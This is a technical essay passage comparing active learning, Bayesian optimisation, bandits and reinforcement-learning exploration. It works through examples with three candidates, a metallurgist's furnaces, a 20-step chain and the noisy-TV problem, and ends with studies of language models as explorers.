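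The third remedy is so simple that Bayesian optimisation's reputation for failing in high dimensions probably came partly from a poor default. The remedy still assumes that the function is smoother in each direction, and no prior can make a search over twenty inputs work well if they all matter and interact sharply.

### Neural networks and language models as surrogates

The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of results, so it is trivial for fifty castings but impractical for hundreds of thousands of simulations. In 2015 Snoek and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that turns each input into a list of features, and fitted a Bayesian linear model to those features. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of results. The tabular foundation models described earlier can also serve as surrogates, without a kernel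 fitted to each problem.

Language models can add knowledge that isn't in the measurements. LLAMBO (Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier settings and their results in words to a language model, then prompts it to propose new settings and predict how they will perform. This should help most at the start, when a Gaussian process has almost no data but a language model may have been trained on text about similar alloys. Kristiadi and colleagues tested language models as surrogates for molecules in the same year, and found them useful only if their training had included chemistry data. Language models are much stronger now, but the acquisition functions still need a reliable standard deviation. If a surrogate wrongly predicts a poor result for B with too small a standard deviation, expected improvement will never choose it. The guarantees for GP-UCB don't apply to language-model surrogates,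 because their proofs use the formulas for the Gaussian posterior.

### Finding the best score, and using several furnaces

To choose the next query, the program maximises the acquisition function, which usually has many peaks. This is easier than the original problem because each evaluation takes a fraction of a second. If the candidates form a pool, the program can score them all. For continuous inputs, Brochu and colleagues use DIRECT, which repeatedly divides the range into smaller rectangles, while other programs climb uphill from many starting points. Expected improvement can be hard to climb because parts of its surface are practically flat. For example, an input with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement over 1.0 of about 10⁻²⁵. Ament and colleagues showed in 2023 that using the logarithm of expected improvement largely fixes this.

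It is also unclear which acquisition function to use. Brochu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a bandit algorithm chose among several in each round. On standard test problems, this almost always did better than the best single acquisition function.

If the metallurgist has four furnaces, she wants four mixtures at once, but the four highest-scoring mixtures will tend to be nearly identical, as with batches in active learning. A popular fix is the *kriging believer*, named after geostatisticians' term for this kind of interpolation. The program treats each mixture still in a furnace as if it had come out exactly as predicted, updates the surrogate and chooses the next mixture. If B is in the first furnace, the program records its predicted value, 0.8, as the result, B's standard deviation drops to zero, and A goes into the second furnace.

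That treats a prediction as an observed result. *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds* (Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno, 2026) replaces the predicted value with a random draw from the posterior. For B the draw might be 0.4, which steers the next furnace away from B, or 1.3, which favours mixtures near it. Under the surrogate, these pretend results have the same distribution as the real ones. This makes it possible to prove, for suitable acquisition functions, a bound on average simple regret that doesn't depend on the number of furnaces.

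Other methods with guarantees have different weaknesses. Parallel Thompson sampling draws a separate function for each furnace, so two draws may peak in almost the same place. Parallel versions of GP-UCB often explore too much. The computation needed to score whole batches jointly grows rapidly with the number of furnaces. The randomised rule of Sugiura and colleagues needs little more computation than choosing one query at a time. It also works when the furnaces finish at different times, because the program can fill each one as soon as it is free.

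## Are the three frameworks one problem?

One formula covers active learning, Bayesian optimisation and bandits, but each uses a different utility, so the same posterior can lead to three different queries. Most realistic problems are too complex to solve the formula exactly, so practical methods approximate it, and an approximation that works for one utility can fail for another.

Suppose a program has data D and *n* queries left. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for receiving answer *y* to query *x*, and let *V*ₙ(D) be the highest total utility the program can expect from here on. Then

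*V*ₙ(D) = max over *x* of E_y[*r*(*x*, *y*) + *V*ₙ₋₁(D + (*x*, *y*))]

where E_y averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probability under the posterior. *V*₀(D) is the value of the final dataset. In a bandit problem, *r* is the reward from each pull and *V*₀ is zero. In active learning and Bayesian optimisation, *r* is zero and only *V*₀ counts. For active learning *V*₀ is the expected prediction error with a minus sign, and for Bayesian optimisation it is the expected value of the point the program recommends.

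Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, write a similar objective for all three frameworks and for robots that explore their surroundings. They leave the costs and the measure of error open, and call the problem intractable in general. Most programs therefore look only one query ahead and choose the *x* with the largest expected gain:

Gain(*x*) = E_y[U(D + (*x*, *y*))] − U(D)

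Here U(D) is the utility if the program stopped now. If some queries cost more than others, the program can divide each query's gain by its cost.

This formula is expected error reduction when the utility is prediction error, and the knowledge gradient when the utility is the value of the recommended point. For a bandit, U(D) is the reward collected so far, so the expected gain from a pull is the arm's expected reward, and the formula gives the greedy rule that can get stuck on the worse arm. A bandit calculation can favour exploration only if it includes rewards from later rounds. Looking one step ahead leaves those rewards out, and the confidence radius in UCB1 and the random draws in Thompson sampling substitute for that missing part of the calculation.

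### One posterior, three choices

Suppose a program has independent, normally distributed beliefs about three candidates. A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, B has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, and C has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4. A query reveals a candidate's value exactly. The expected gain from one query depends on the utility:

| Framework | What counts as gain | A | B | C |
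|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, last round | Reward from this query | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Rise in the expected value of the recommended candidate | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Active learning | Fall in total squared prediction error | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |

The greedy rule picks A. Bayesian optimisation picks B, which has a 31 per cent chance of exceeding A's expected value. C could exceed that value by more, but has only a 7 per cent chance of exceeding it at all. The active learner picks C because C accounts for most of its prediction error, even though C is probably the worst candidate. Uncertainty sampling, which queries the candidate with the largest standard deviation, also picks C.

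An optimistic rule can make any of these choices, depending on its margin. The program takes A if the margin is below two thirds of a standard deviation, B if it is between two thirds and 2.5, and C if it is above 2.5. With a margin of one standard deviation, for example, A scores 10.5, B 11 and C 8. Thompson sampling would pick A about 64 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 6 per cent.

A bandit player's best choice also depends on how many rounds are left. Trying B once instead of A lowers the expected reward in that round by 1, but raises it by 0.40 in every later round, since the player can stay with B if it turns out to be better. This is worthwhile if at least three more rounds follow. Trying C lowers the expected reward by 6 and adds only 0.12 to each later round, so it takes just over 50 more rounds to make up the loss.

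### Does active learning exploit anything?

*Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (Di Fiore, Nardelli and Mainini, 2023) relates the two fields through their criteria for choosing queries. It uses three criteria from active learning: *informativeness* is how much a query contributes to the goal, *representativeness* is how many other points it resembles, and *diversity* is how widely the queries spread over the range. It matches these to the two aims of Bayesian optimisation, pairing informativeness with exploitation and the other two with exploration. In this scheme, expected improvement combines both aims, while probability of improvement is mostly exploitation.

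Pairing informativeness with exploitation leads to a contradiction. Di Fiore and colleagues classify uncertainty sampling as a purely informativeness-based method, which would make it exploitation, but they also define exploration as sampling where the surrogate is most uncertain. Candidate C, which uncertainty sampling chooses, is therefore an example of both. The comparison is still useful for engineers who know only one of the fields, since in both they have to decide how far to concentrate their queries and how far to spread them.

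Their illustration hides the problem because it uses an optimisation task. A farmer can inspect five places in a wheat field and wants to find where the wheat is lowest, because that is where it needs water. The informative places are then the ones with low wheat, so seeking information is the same as seeking a good result. If she wanted a map of wheat height across the whole field, she would have no reason to prefer low wheat to high.

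Pure active learning has no exploitation in the usual sense, because a label of "tumour" is no more valuable to the hospital's classifier than a label of "healthy".

Active learning has a similar trade-off, though, when the model's settings are unknown. In *Nonmyopic ε-Bayes-Optimal Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, Hoang, Low and colleagues (2014) study a program that maps something like pollution by measuring it at a limited number of places. They call it "exploitation" to measure where the map would improve most if the current beliefs about the kernel were right, and "exploration" to measure where the result would reveal more about the kernel.

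These aims can conflict. Suppose the metallurgist doesn't know whether her length scale is 50 degrees or 200, and has one exact measurement at 700 degrees. If she measures next at 750 degrees, there is a 57 per cent chance that the two strengths will differ by more than half a prior standard deviation if the length scale is 50, but only a 4 per cent chance if it is 200. That makes the second measurement a good test of the length scale. At 1,100 degrees the chances are 72 and 70 per cent, so she would learn almost nothing about the length scale from measuring there, although she would cover a part of the range she knows little about.

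Exploitation in this sense still means acting on current knowledge, but the result is a better model. Active learning papers that report a balance of exploration and exploitation may therefore describe a different balance from the one in bandit problems.

### Classifiers as arms

Ganti and Gray (2013), in *Building Bridges*, turn active learning into a bandit problem. Each arm is a possible classifier, not an example to label, so finding the classifier with the lowest error corresponds to finding the arm with the lowest loss.

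The analogy has two gaps. First, it isn't obvious what it means to pull a classifier. Ganti and Gray use the optimism of UCB1. The program computes a lower confidence bound on each classifier's error, adds a term that keeps the estimates stable, and selects the classifier with the lowest bound. Second, the oracle returns a label rather than a loss. They use each label to estimate the selected classifier's error more precisely. The program draws its next query at random, with higher probabilities for examples that contribute more to the variance of that estimate.

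The program can't compute an unlabelled example's true loss, so it uses the loss the example would have if the classifier's prediction were right. With logistic loss, a scan on the classifier's boundary gets about 14 times the weight of one whose predicted label has a 95 per cent probability. Every example also keeps a small minimum probability of being queried. As in Exp3, the program divides each observed loss by the probability of the query that revealed it.

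The resulting algorithm did better than earlier active learners on some standard datasets. This result shows that confidence bounds are useful for choosing which examples to label, but not that the two problems are the same. In a standard bandit problem, a pull provides information about one arm, while a label helps to evaluate every classifier at once. Pulling a bad arm also loses reward, whereas evaluating a bad classifier only uses up a label. The closest bandit problem is best-arm identification, where only the final recommendation counts.

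### Finding everything above a threshold

*Level-set estimation* shares features with both active learning and Bayesian optimisation. The program has to find all inputs where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, for example every part of a lake with too much algae. It predicts a label for each input, "above" or "below", as in active learning. But it learns about a numerical function from measurements that take a lot of time or money, as in Bayesian optimisation. It doesn't need precise estimates where the function's value is far from the threshold.

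*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) measures the program's confidence about an input as the difference between the probabilities that it is above and below the threshold. A program that always queries the input with the lowest confidence can get stuck. With a threshold of 10, the confidence is 0 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.87 for C, so the program would query A, even though A's value is already known to within about 0.5. If measurements are noisy and A's true value is very close to 10, the program may keep querying A instead of B.

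Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016), in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, use one algorithm for both level-set estimation and Bayesian optimisation. The program keeps a list of undecided candidates and chooses the query that most reduces their total variance per unit of cost. Once a candidate's uncertainty is below a target, reducing it further earns no credit until the program lowers the target for all of them. Only the definition of "undecided" depends on the task:

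- In Bayesian optimisation, a candidate is undecided if its upper confidence bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
- In level-set estimation, a candidate is undecided if the threshold lies between its two bounds.

With margins of one standard deviation, A lies between 9.5 and 10.5, B between 7 and 11, and C between 0 and 8. If the aim is to find the maximum, the program drops C, because 8 is below A's lower bound of 9.5. It then queries B, the more uncertain of the remaining two. If the aim is to find everything above 6, the program queries C, because the ranges for A and B are entirely above 6 and C's is not. If every candidate always counted as undecided, the program would reduce variance everywhere, like an active learner.

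This is the most convincing of the unifications, because a single theorem bounds the cost of reaching a given accuracy in both tasks. In their experiments, Bogunovic and colleagues still used wider margins for level sets than for optimisation, because they found that a little more exploration helped there. Their algorithm also does not address the usual bandit problem, because it does not reward high values measured during the search.

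### Paying regret for information

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, bring rewards and information into one score. For each action, their method calculates the expected regret Δ and the information gain *g* about which action is best. It then chooses the probabilities of the actions to minimise the *information ratio*:

Ψ = Δ² / *g*

where Δ and *g* are averages over those probabilities. It never needs to randomise between more than two actions.

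For the three candidates, choosing A has an expected regret of 0.52 but provides only 0.03 bits of information about which candidate is best. Choosing B has an expected regret of 1.52 and provides 0.65 bits. The ratio is lowest if the program picks A about 57 per cent of the time and B about 43 per cent. It never picks C, which has an expected regret of 6.52.

The square comes from the regret bound. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in a round is √(Ψ*g*). The information from all rounds together cannot exceed H, the entropy of the initial beliefs about which action is best. If the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

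E[R(*T*)] ≤ √(Ψ H *T*)

The ratio is smaller when one action reveals more about the others. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most *K*/2 with *K* actions, or at most 1/2 if the player also sees the reward every other action would have given. With 100 actions that are equally likely to be best and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 1,520 if the player sees only the chosen action's reward and 152 if the player sees them all.

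Russo and Van Roy also show how badly other rules can do when the most informative action is a poor one. In one example, exactly one of *K* arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra arm's reward is 1/2 if the first arm is the good one, 1/4 if it is the second, 1/6 if it is the third, and so on, so pulling it once identifies the good arm. UCB algorithms and Thompson sampling never pull the extra arm, because it can't be the best. With *K* = 100, they try the other arms one by one and fail about 50 times on average. Information-directed sampling pulls the extra arm once and then always chooses correctly.

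The information an algorithm seeks has to be relevant to its goal. In another example, a shop can show a customer any set of products, and the customer picks their favourite. Showing every product is always best. Under a rule that rewards information about all of the customer's preferences, the shop would hide the favourite to find out the second choice, then hide that one too. Information-directed sampling would show everything, because the best action is already known and there is nothing to learn about it. BALD has a similar problem when it uses labels to learn about parameters that don't affect the predictions.

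In simulations of standard bandit problems, information-directed sampling had lower regret than UCB algorithms and Thompson sampling. Its main drawback is that the information gain is hard to calculate for many models. It also looks only one round ahead, to approximate a longer plan that would be infeasible to compute.

### When a program can plan its queries in advance

All three frameworks use earlier answers to choose later queries, but this isn't always necessary. With a fixed kernel and noise level, the posterior variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the answers, so a program meant only to reduce total variance could decide at the start to query C, then B, then A. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes methods that rely on the same property.

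Bayesian optimisation can't do this without performing worse, because the best next query depends on the last result. Suppose the program has queried B. If B's value is 12, A almost certainly can't beat it, so only C is worth trying. If B's value is 10, it equals A's expected value. The program then queries A next, because A's expected gain is 0.20 and C's is 0.12.

Many active learners need the answers too, so this isn't simply a difference between learning and optimising. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, use the single-threshold problem, where binary search needs only ten labels for 1,000 patients. A program that had to choose 250 patients in advance would have less than an even chance of finding the exact threshold. Its list would have to include at least one of the two patients closest to the threshold, one on each side, and each has only about a one in four chance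 of being on the list.

Each answer in the binary search changes which patients the classifier is uncertain about, whereas in a Gaussian process with fixed settings, a measured value, however surprising, affects only the mean and not the uncertainty.

The settings are rarely known in practice. When the program also has to learn the length scale, a surprising result changes its estimate of its uncertainty everywhere else, so earlier answers become useful again. In *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, Krause and Guestrin analyse when a sequential strategy is significantly better than a fixed set of locations. Hoang and colleagues say that Krause and Guestrin's algorithm explores until it can verify that switching to greedy exploitation would lose no more than a chosen amount, but object that it is unclear how to set that amount for a given budget.

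### Why exact planning is intractable

Each additional query in the formula for *V*ₙ(D) multiplies the number of cases to consider. For the hospital's archive, three steps produce about 10¹⁵ combinations of queries and answers. If the queries return numerical measurements instead, each one has infinitely many possible answers.

Hoang and colleagues show that a program can find a mapping plan as close to the best one as desired by considering a finite sample of answers at each step. But with ten sampled answers at each of 100 places, a plan of five measurements still has about 10¹⁵ branches, so they also developed a version that can stop early and use the best plan found so far. Golovin and Krause point out that planning with incomplete information is, in general, PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Faster computers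 would therefore add only a few steps to the plan.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

Golovin and Krause identified a condition under which planning isn't needed. A utility is *adaptive submodular* if the expected gain from a query never rises as more answers come in. If it also never has a negative expected gain from any query, a program that always picks the query with the largest expected gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the expected utility of the best plan with the same number of queries.

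The proof compares the program with the best plan for *k* queries. Because gains never rise, adding all *k* of the plan's queries to the program's current data could increase the utility by at most *k* times the largest gain available now. The program's next query therefore closes, on average, at least 1/*k* of the gap between its utility and the plan's. After *k* queries, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e. If the program has twice as many queries as the plan, the guarantee rises to 86 per cent.

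In active learning without noise, Golovin and Krause prove that ruling out wrong classifiers has this diminishing-returns property. They use it to bound how many labels a one-step rule needs to find the right classifier, but the bound is loose. For a million equally likely classifiers, it allows about 220 times as many labels as the best plan needs. They acknowledge that other proofs give tighter bounds, but argue that theirs is easier to extend. The information gain in a Gaussian process with fixed settings also has diminishing returns, which is the basis for the earlier figure of 63 per cent for measurements planned in advance.

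Bayesian optimisation usually lacks the property, because a good result makes nearby points more worth testing. Suppose the metallurgist's best strength so far is two prior standard deviations above the mean and came from a distant temperature. The expected improvement at 725 degrees is then about 0.008, but it rises to 0.09 if she measures 700 degrees and finds the same strength there. Golovin and Krause knew of no guarantee of this kind for Bayesian optimisation. The regret bounds for GP-UCB are a different kind of result, since they compare the program with a player who already knows the maximum.

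Bandit rewards lack the property too, because a success raises the expected reward from the next pull of the same arm. Even the knowledge gradient can fail on bandit problems. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, one arm is known to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 or 0.25, and the chance that it is the better kind is 0.2. One success would raise the second arm's expected reward only to 0.46, too low to make the player switch. The knowledge gradient therefore assigns a value of zero to pulling that arm, and the player never tries it, even though two successes in a row would raise its expected reward to 0.60.

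Queries that are useless alone but valuable together can make the problem much harder. Golovin and Krause construct treasure hunts in which the answers to a group of queries together reveal where the prize is. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of what the best plan achieves.

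## What changes when actions shape future data?

In the bandit problems above, a pull doesn't affect which options the player has next, but many real decisions do. If a doctor operates on a patient, some drugs become unsuitable and others become possible. She can also find out how well a drug works after surgery only by operating first. *Reinforcement learning* deals with problems like this. At each step, the program observes a *state*, such as the patient's condition, and takes an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, such as a full course of treatment. A bandit problem is the special case with a single state and rollouts of one step.

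The value of an action is its own reward plus the rewards it makes possible later:

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + max over *a*′ of Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s*′ is the state that follows when the program takes action *a* in state *s*, and the second term is zero once the rollout ends. Likewise, an action that gives the program no new information can still be worth taking if it leads to a state where the program can learn something. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls planning for this later learning *deep exploration*.

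### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose a program must make 20 choices in a row, each between two actions. The correct action leads to the next choice, the wrong one ends the rollout, and only the twentieth correct action brings a reward. Until the program first reaches the end, it earns nothing, so it cannot learn from rewards which actions are correct. If it acts at random, a rollout succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and each extra choice halves that. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a chain like this to illustrate why games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are difficult.

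Epsilon-greedy doesn't help, because the greedy action is a guess until the first reward arrives. It does far worse if every correct action carries a small penalty. The greedy choice is then the wrong action, so with ε = 0.1 the program picks the correct one only 5 per cent of the time, and the chance of 20 correct actions in a row falls to about one in 10²⁶. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* points out this bias in what it calls *dithering*, which was the most common way to explore in reinforcement learning at the time.

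A program that plans its exploration finds the reward quickly. It repeats the correct actions it has found so far, then tries an untested action at the next choice. If that action ends the rollout, the other action must be correct. The program therefore fails at most 20 times before it reaches the reward, and 10 times on average.

The test is this hard only if the correct action varies along the chain. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) notes that when the correct action is always "right", a neural network can generalise from the first few steps and suddenly solve the whole chain. Real tasks often have similar structure, so one in a million is a worst case.

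### Bonuses for unfamiliar actions

One way to plan exploration is to add a bonus to the reward for actions the program has rarely taken, such as 1/√*n*(*s*, *a*), where *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times it has taken action *a* in state *s*. The program must include the bonus when it calculates Q, so that the bonus also raises the value of earlier actions that lead to it.

Suppose the program has worked out the first nine choices in the chain, and has taken the correct first action nine times and the wrong one once. If it compared only the immediate bonuses, it would take the wrong action, which has a bonus of 1, against 0.33 for the correct one. But the wrong action ends the rollout. The correct one lets the program collect a bonus of at least 0.33 at each of the nine known steps, for a total of at least 3, and then leads to choices it has never faced.

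An optimistic program assumes that every untested action leads to the highest possible reward until experience contradicts this, and it follows the plan that looks best under that assumption. This extends the idea behind UCB1 from single pulls to whole plans. In the chain, it produces the search with at most 20 failures. If the outcomes were partly random, the program would have to try each action several times before ruling it out.

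Counts are of little use when states rarely repeat exactly, as with camera images. *Random network distillation* instead trains one neural network to predict the output that another network, with fixed random weights, gives for each image. The prediction error is usually larger on unfamiliar images than on images like those the first network has trained on, so it can serve as the bonus.

### Sampling a whole environment

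Thompson sampling also extends to many steps. Strens proposed the extension, *posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, in 2000. Before each rollout, the program does the following:

1. Draw one complete environment from the posterior, with a definite reward and next state (or distribution over next states) for every action.
2. Work out the best policy for that environment.
3. Follow this policy for the whole rollout.
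4. Update the posterior with everything that happened.

In the chain, each draw contains the correct actions found so far and a random guess for every later choice, so the program fails ten times on average here too.

RiverSwim, a standard test, shows why the program should draw one environment and keep it for a whole rollout. A swimmer starts at the downstream end of a river, where staying put earns 0.005 a step, while the upstream end offers a reward of 1. Each stroke upstream succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. If the program drew a new environment at every step, some draws would send the swimmer upstream and others back, so it might rarely get far. With one draw per rollout, the swimmer keeps trying to go upstream for as long as that is the best action in the drawn environment.

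Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, prove that when a Gaussian process describes how states change, the expected regret after *T* steps is on the order of

*H* √(γ_T *T*)

ignoring logarithms, where *H* is the length of a rollout and γ_T is the expected information gain. This is the growth rate of GP-UCB's bound multiplied by *H*. Part of the difficulty was that noise can push the state anywhere. Over an unlimited range, the maximum information gain grows in proportion to *T*, which would make the bound useless. Flynn and colleagues show that the states the program actually visits very probably stay within a region whose radius grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

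The proof assumes that the program already knows the reward function and can compute the best policy for any environment it draws. Both the posterior and this policy are hard to compute for large environments, so many practical systems use simpler bonuses.

### The noise trap

One such bonus is the program's own prediction error. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training a model to predict the next observation and rewarding the program for actions whose results the model predicts badly. The program then collects data where its model is weak and moves on once the predictions improve. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) found that programs trained only on this kind of reward learned to play many Atari games without receiving the games' scores.

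The method fails when the program can observe pure noise, such as a television showing static. Suppose the screen has 200 pixels, each on or off at random. The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) stays at √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however much data the model gets. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) shows more generally that, when error is measured as log loss, the reward converges to the entropy of the next observation instead of to zero. The static therefore keeps producing reward after the learnable parts of the environment have stopped, and the program learns to stay in front of the television.

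*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the lack of data is a reason to explore. A program that seeks out prediction error could therefore also get stuck watching a film on television, if the film were too complicated for its model.

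Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, and cells in the other half showed fresh static at every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured the model's average error on the learnable half, over five runs:

| Reward for exploring | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
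| Random network distillation, applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Fall in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

The program that sought prediction error soon spent all its time in the static, and learned far less than one that moved at random. The poor result for visit counts is surprising, because counts don't depend on what the screen shows. Bhaskara and Wang point out that using counts spreads visits over all cells, including those where there is nothing to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, since random movement doesn't take learnability into account either and did much better.

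The paper's own reward takes the model's error and subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain after training, which leaves roughly the epistemic part. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the model's error on each observation just after an update. Learning how hard a cell is to predict is easier than predicting its pixels, and the critic came within 5 per cent of the true noise floor after about 400 steps. The critic also discounts patterns that the model is too simple to learn, so it should help with the film as well as the static.

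Another remedy is to train several models and reward the program for visiting places where they disagree, as in query by committee. Once every model predicts 0.5 for every random pixel, the reward for watching static disappears. Until then, the models may disagree because each has fitted different noise.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes a reward for *learning progress*, the fall in the model's error between one update and the next. A separate network predicts the earlier error, because a single measurement is too noisy. Under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, the paper proves that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Hou, An and Du tested the reward on a simulated car with an extra action that froze the car and returned random observations. Adding this action reduced the share of states visited from 77 to 67 per cent when the program was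 rewarded for learning progress, and from 91 to 61 per cent when it was rewarded for disagreement between models. Rewarding learning progress was therefore more robust to noise but led to less exploration without it. With only five runs, the difference between 67 and 61 per cent could be chance.

The largest fall, from 91 to 13 per cent, was for a method that measures prediction error only on features the program can influence. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as a way to ignore irrelevant noise. The method can ignore static from a television the program cannot control, but not when the program has the remote, because the static then depends on its actions.

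### Does supervised learning need exploration?

All of these methods explore inside a given environment. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that this isn't enough, and that supervised learning needs exploration too. A dataset or simulator contains only what somebody put into it, and the world keeps changing afterwards. Exploring inside a simulator affects how often the program meets each situation the simulator can produce, but it can't add new ones. Their example is a virtual assistant that shops and books taxis online. However thoroughly it explores a simulated web, it won't learn to use page designs the simulator lacks.

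*Prioritised training* selects the most useful examples from data already held, while *active collection* obtains new data. Under these definitions, pool-based active learning is a form of prioritised training, even though it pays for new labels, because somebody has already gathered the inputs. A hospital program does prioritised training when it picks 500 of its 50,000 scans to label, and active collection when it requests scans from a clinic with different machines.

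Active collection can happen separately from the deployed model, for example when people gather examples of tasks the model does badly. It can also use the model's interactions with users, but retraining on these without careful selection can reinforce the model's mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues treat supervised and reinforcement learning together by describing a labelled dataset as a decision problem that ends after one step. The state is an input, such as a scan, the action is the predicted label, and the reward is the negative of the prediction's loss. The best policy is then the classifier with the lowest average loss on the dataset.

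This reduction leaves nothing to explore inside the dataset. No action affects the next state, and each label reveals what every possible prediction would have earned, unlike a bandit reward. Any exploration must therefore concern which dataset or environment to train on. Jiang and colleagues propose choosing the task *m* with the highest value of

C(*m*, π) + α Σᵢ D(*m*, *m*ᵢ) − Σₖ βₖ G(*m*, *m*ₖ)

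C is the *learning potential* of the task for the current model π. D measures the distance from the best tasks found so far, which encourages diversity. G measures the distance from a set of real tasks that people have chosen, so subtracting it keeps the search close to those tasks. The weights α and βₖ set how much these distances count.

More scans from the hospital's own machines would be close to the real task, but the classifier might have little left to learn from them. X-rays of animals would be new and learnable, and only the last term would rule them out. Scans from a clinic with different machines could score well on all three terms.

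Jiang and colleagues offer no method for pursuing this criterion, and they don't know how its weights should change over time. They argue convincingly that models need new data, but people already try to collect data that is useful, varied and relevant. The criterion would improve on this if a program could estimate learning potential better than people can.

### Choosing environments by regret

Existing methods do something similar within the range of one adjustable simulator. In *unsupervised environment design*, a teacher program sets the simulator's parameters, such as the position of the walls in a maze, and a student program learns to solve the result. The teacher is trained to maximise the student's regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in that maze and the reward the student gets, and the student is trained to minimise it. If they reach an equilibrium, the student's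 policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but training isn't guaranteed to reach one. Choosing mazes at random corresponds to a teacher that scores every maze equally.

Regret is a better reward for the teacher than the student's failure rate. It is the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the student gets. A teacher rewarded for failures could seal off the exit. The regret in a sealed maze is zero, because no student could do better, and it is close to zero in a maze the student has mastered. If the best possible reward is 0.9 and the student gets 0.3, the regret is 0.6, so the teacher will favour that maze.

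Jiang and colleagues set three conditions for a task to have high learning potential. The student must have room to improve and be able to learn efficiently from the task, and the task's solution must not conflict with the solutions to other tasks. Regret measures only the room for improvement. For a student that acts at random, the chain of 20 choices has a regret of almost 1, while a chain of three has a regret of 0.875. A teacher that maximised true regret would choose the longer chain, from which the student would learn nothing in a million attempts.

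In practice the best possible reward is unknown. Dennis and colleagues, who introduced the approach in 2020, train a second student and estimate regret as the difference between the two students' rewards. If neither can solve the chain of 20, the estimated regret is zero and the teacher gains nothing by choosing it. The estimate is wrong, but it helps here by favouring tasks that a similar learner can already solve. Because of this estimate, the teacher may also pass over a task that both students are about to master.

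### Can a program search for its own tasks?

Generalised exploration relies on these measurements, which are harder to make outside a simulator. Learning potential depends on the current model, so every update makes earlier estimates out of date. A poor estimate can also be worse than none, as the grid experiment showed for prediction error, and an open task space contains far more unlearnable material than that grid, half of which was static.

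The space of possible tasks is also enormous. Jiang and colleagues represent tasks as programs, and acknowledge that an unguided search would produce mostly malformed or meaningless ones. They reject PowerPlay, an earlier proposal to search such programs randomly, as computationally infeasible. Language models now routinely write working programs, so malformed tasks are much less of a problem, but this doesn't determine which working programs are worth training on.

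Staying close to known tasks narrows the search but could exclude an odd-looking task that would have been a useful step towards a harder one. It is also unclear how to tell whether such a search is succeeding. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a program that solves an endless series of new mazes with an ever larger memory. It would score well on novelty and on the number of tasks where it had improved, without getting better at anything else. This doesn't refute their argument that models need new data, but for now it favours searching within a limited range of tasks that people have chosen, with random selection as a check.

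### Language models as explorers

A language model's general knowledge, which may include where a key is likely to be or which reagent is worth trying, could make much of this search unnecessary, but it wasn't enough in early tests. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 matched standard bandit algorithms when the arms' success rates differed by 0.4 or more, but struggled when they differed by 0.2. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o identified the key as a goal, but it couldn't time its jumps and scored nothing.

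Some later agents still behave like the greedy bandit player. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly chose one of two other agents to delegate a task to. In most of the 50-round runs, they settled on one agent within a few rounds, often the worse one, while UCB kept testing both and came to favour the better one. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two recurring failures in longer tasks: attempting actions that are impossible in the current state, and looping through actions that achieve nothing.

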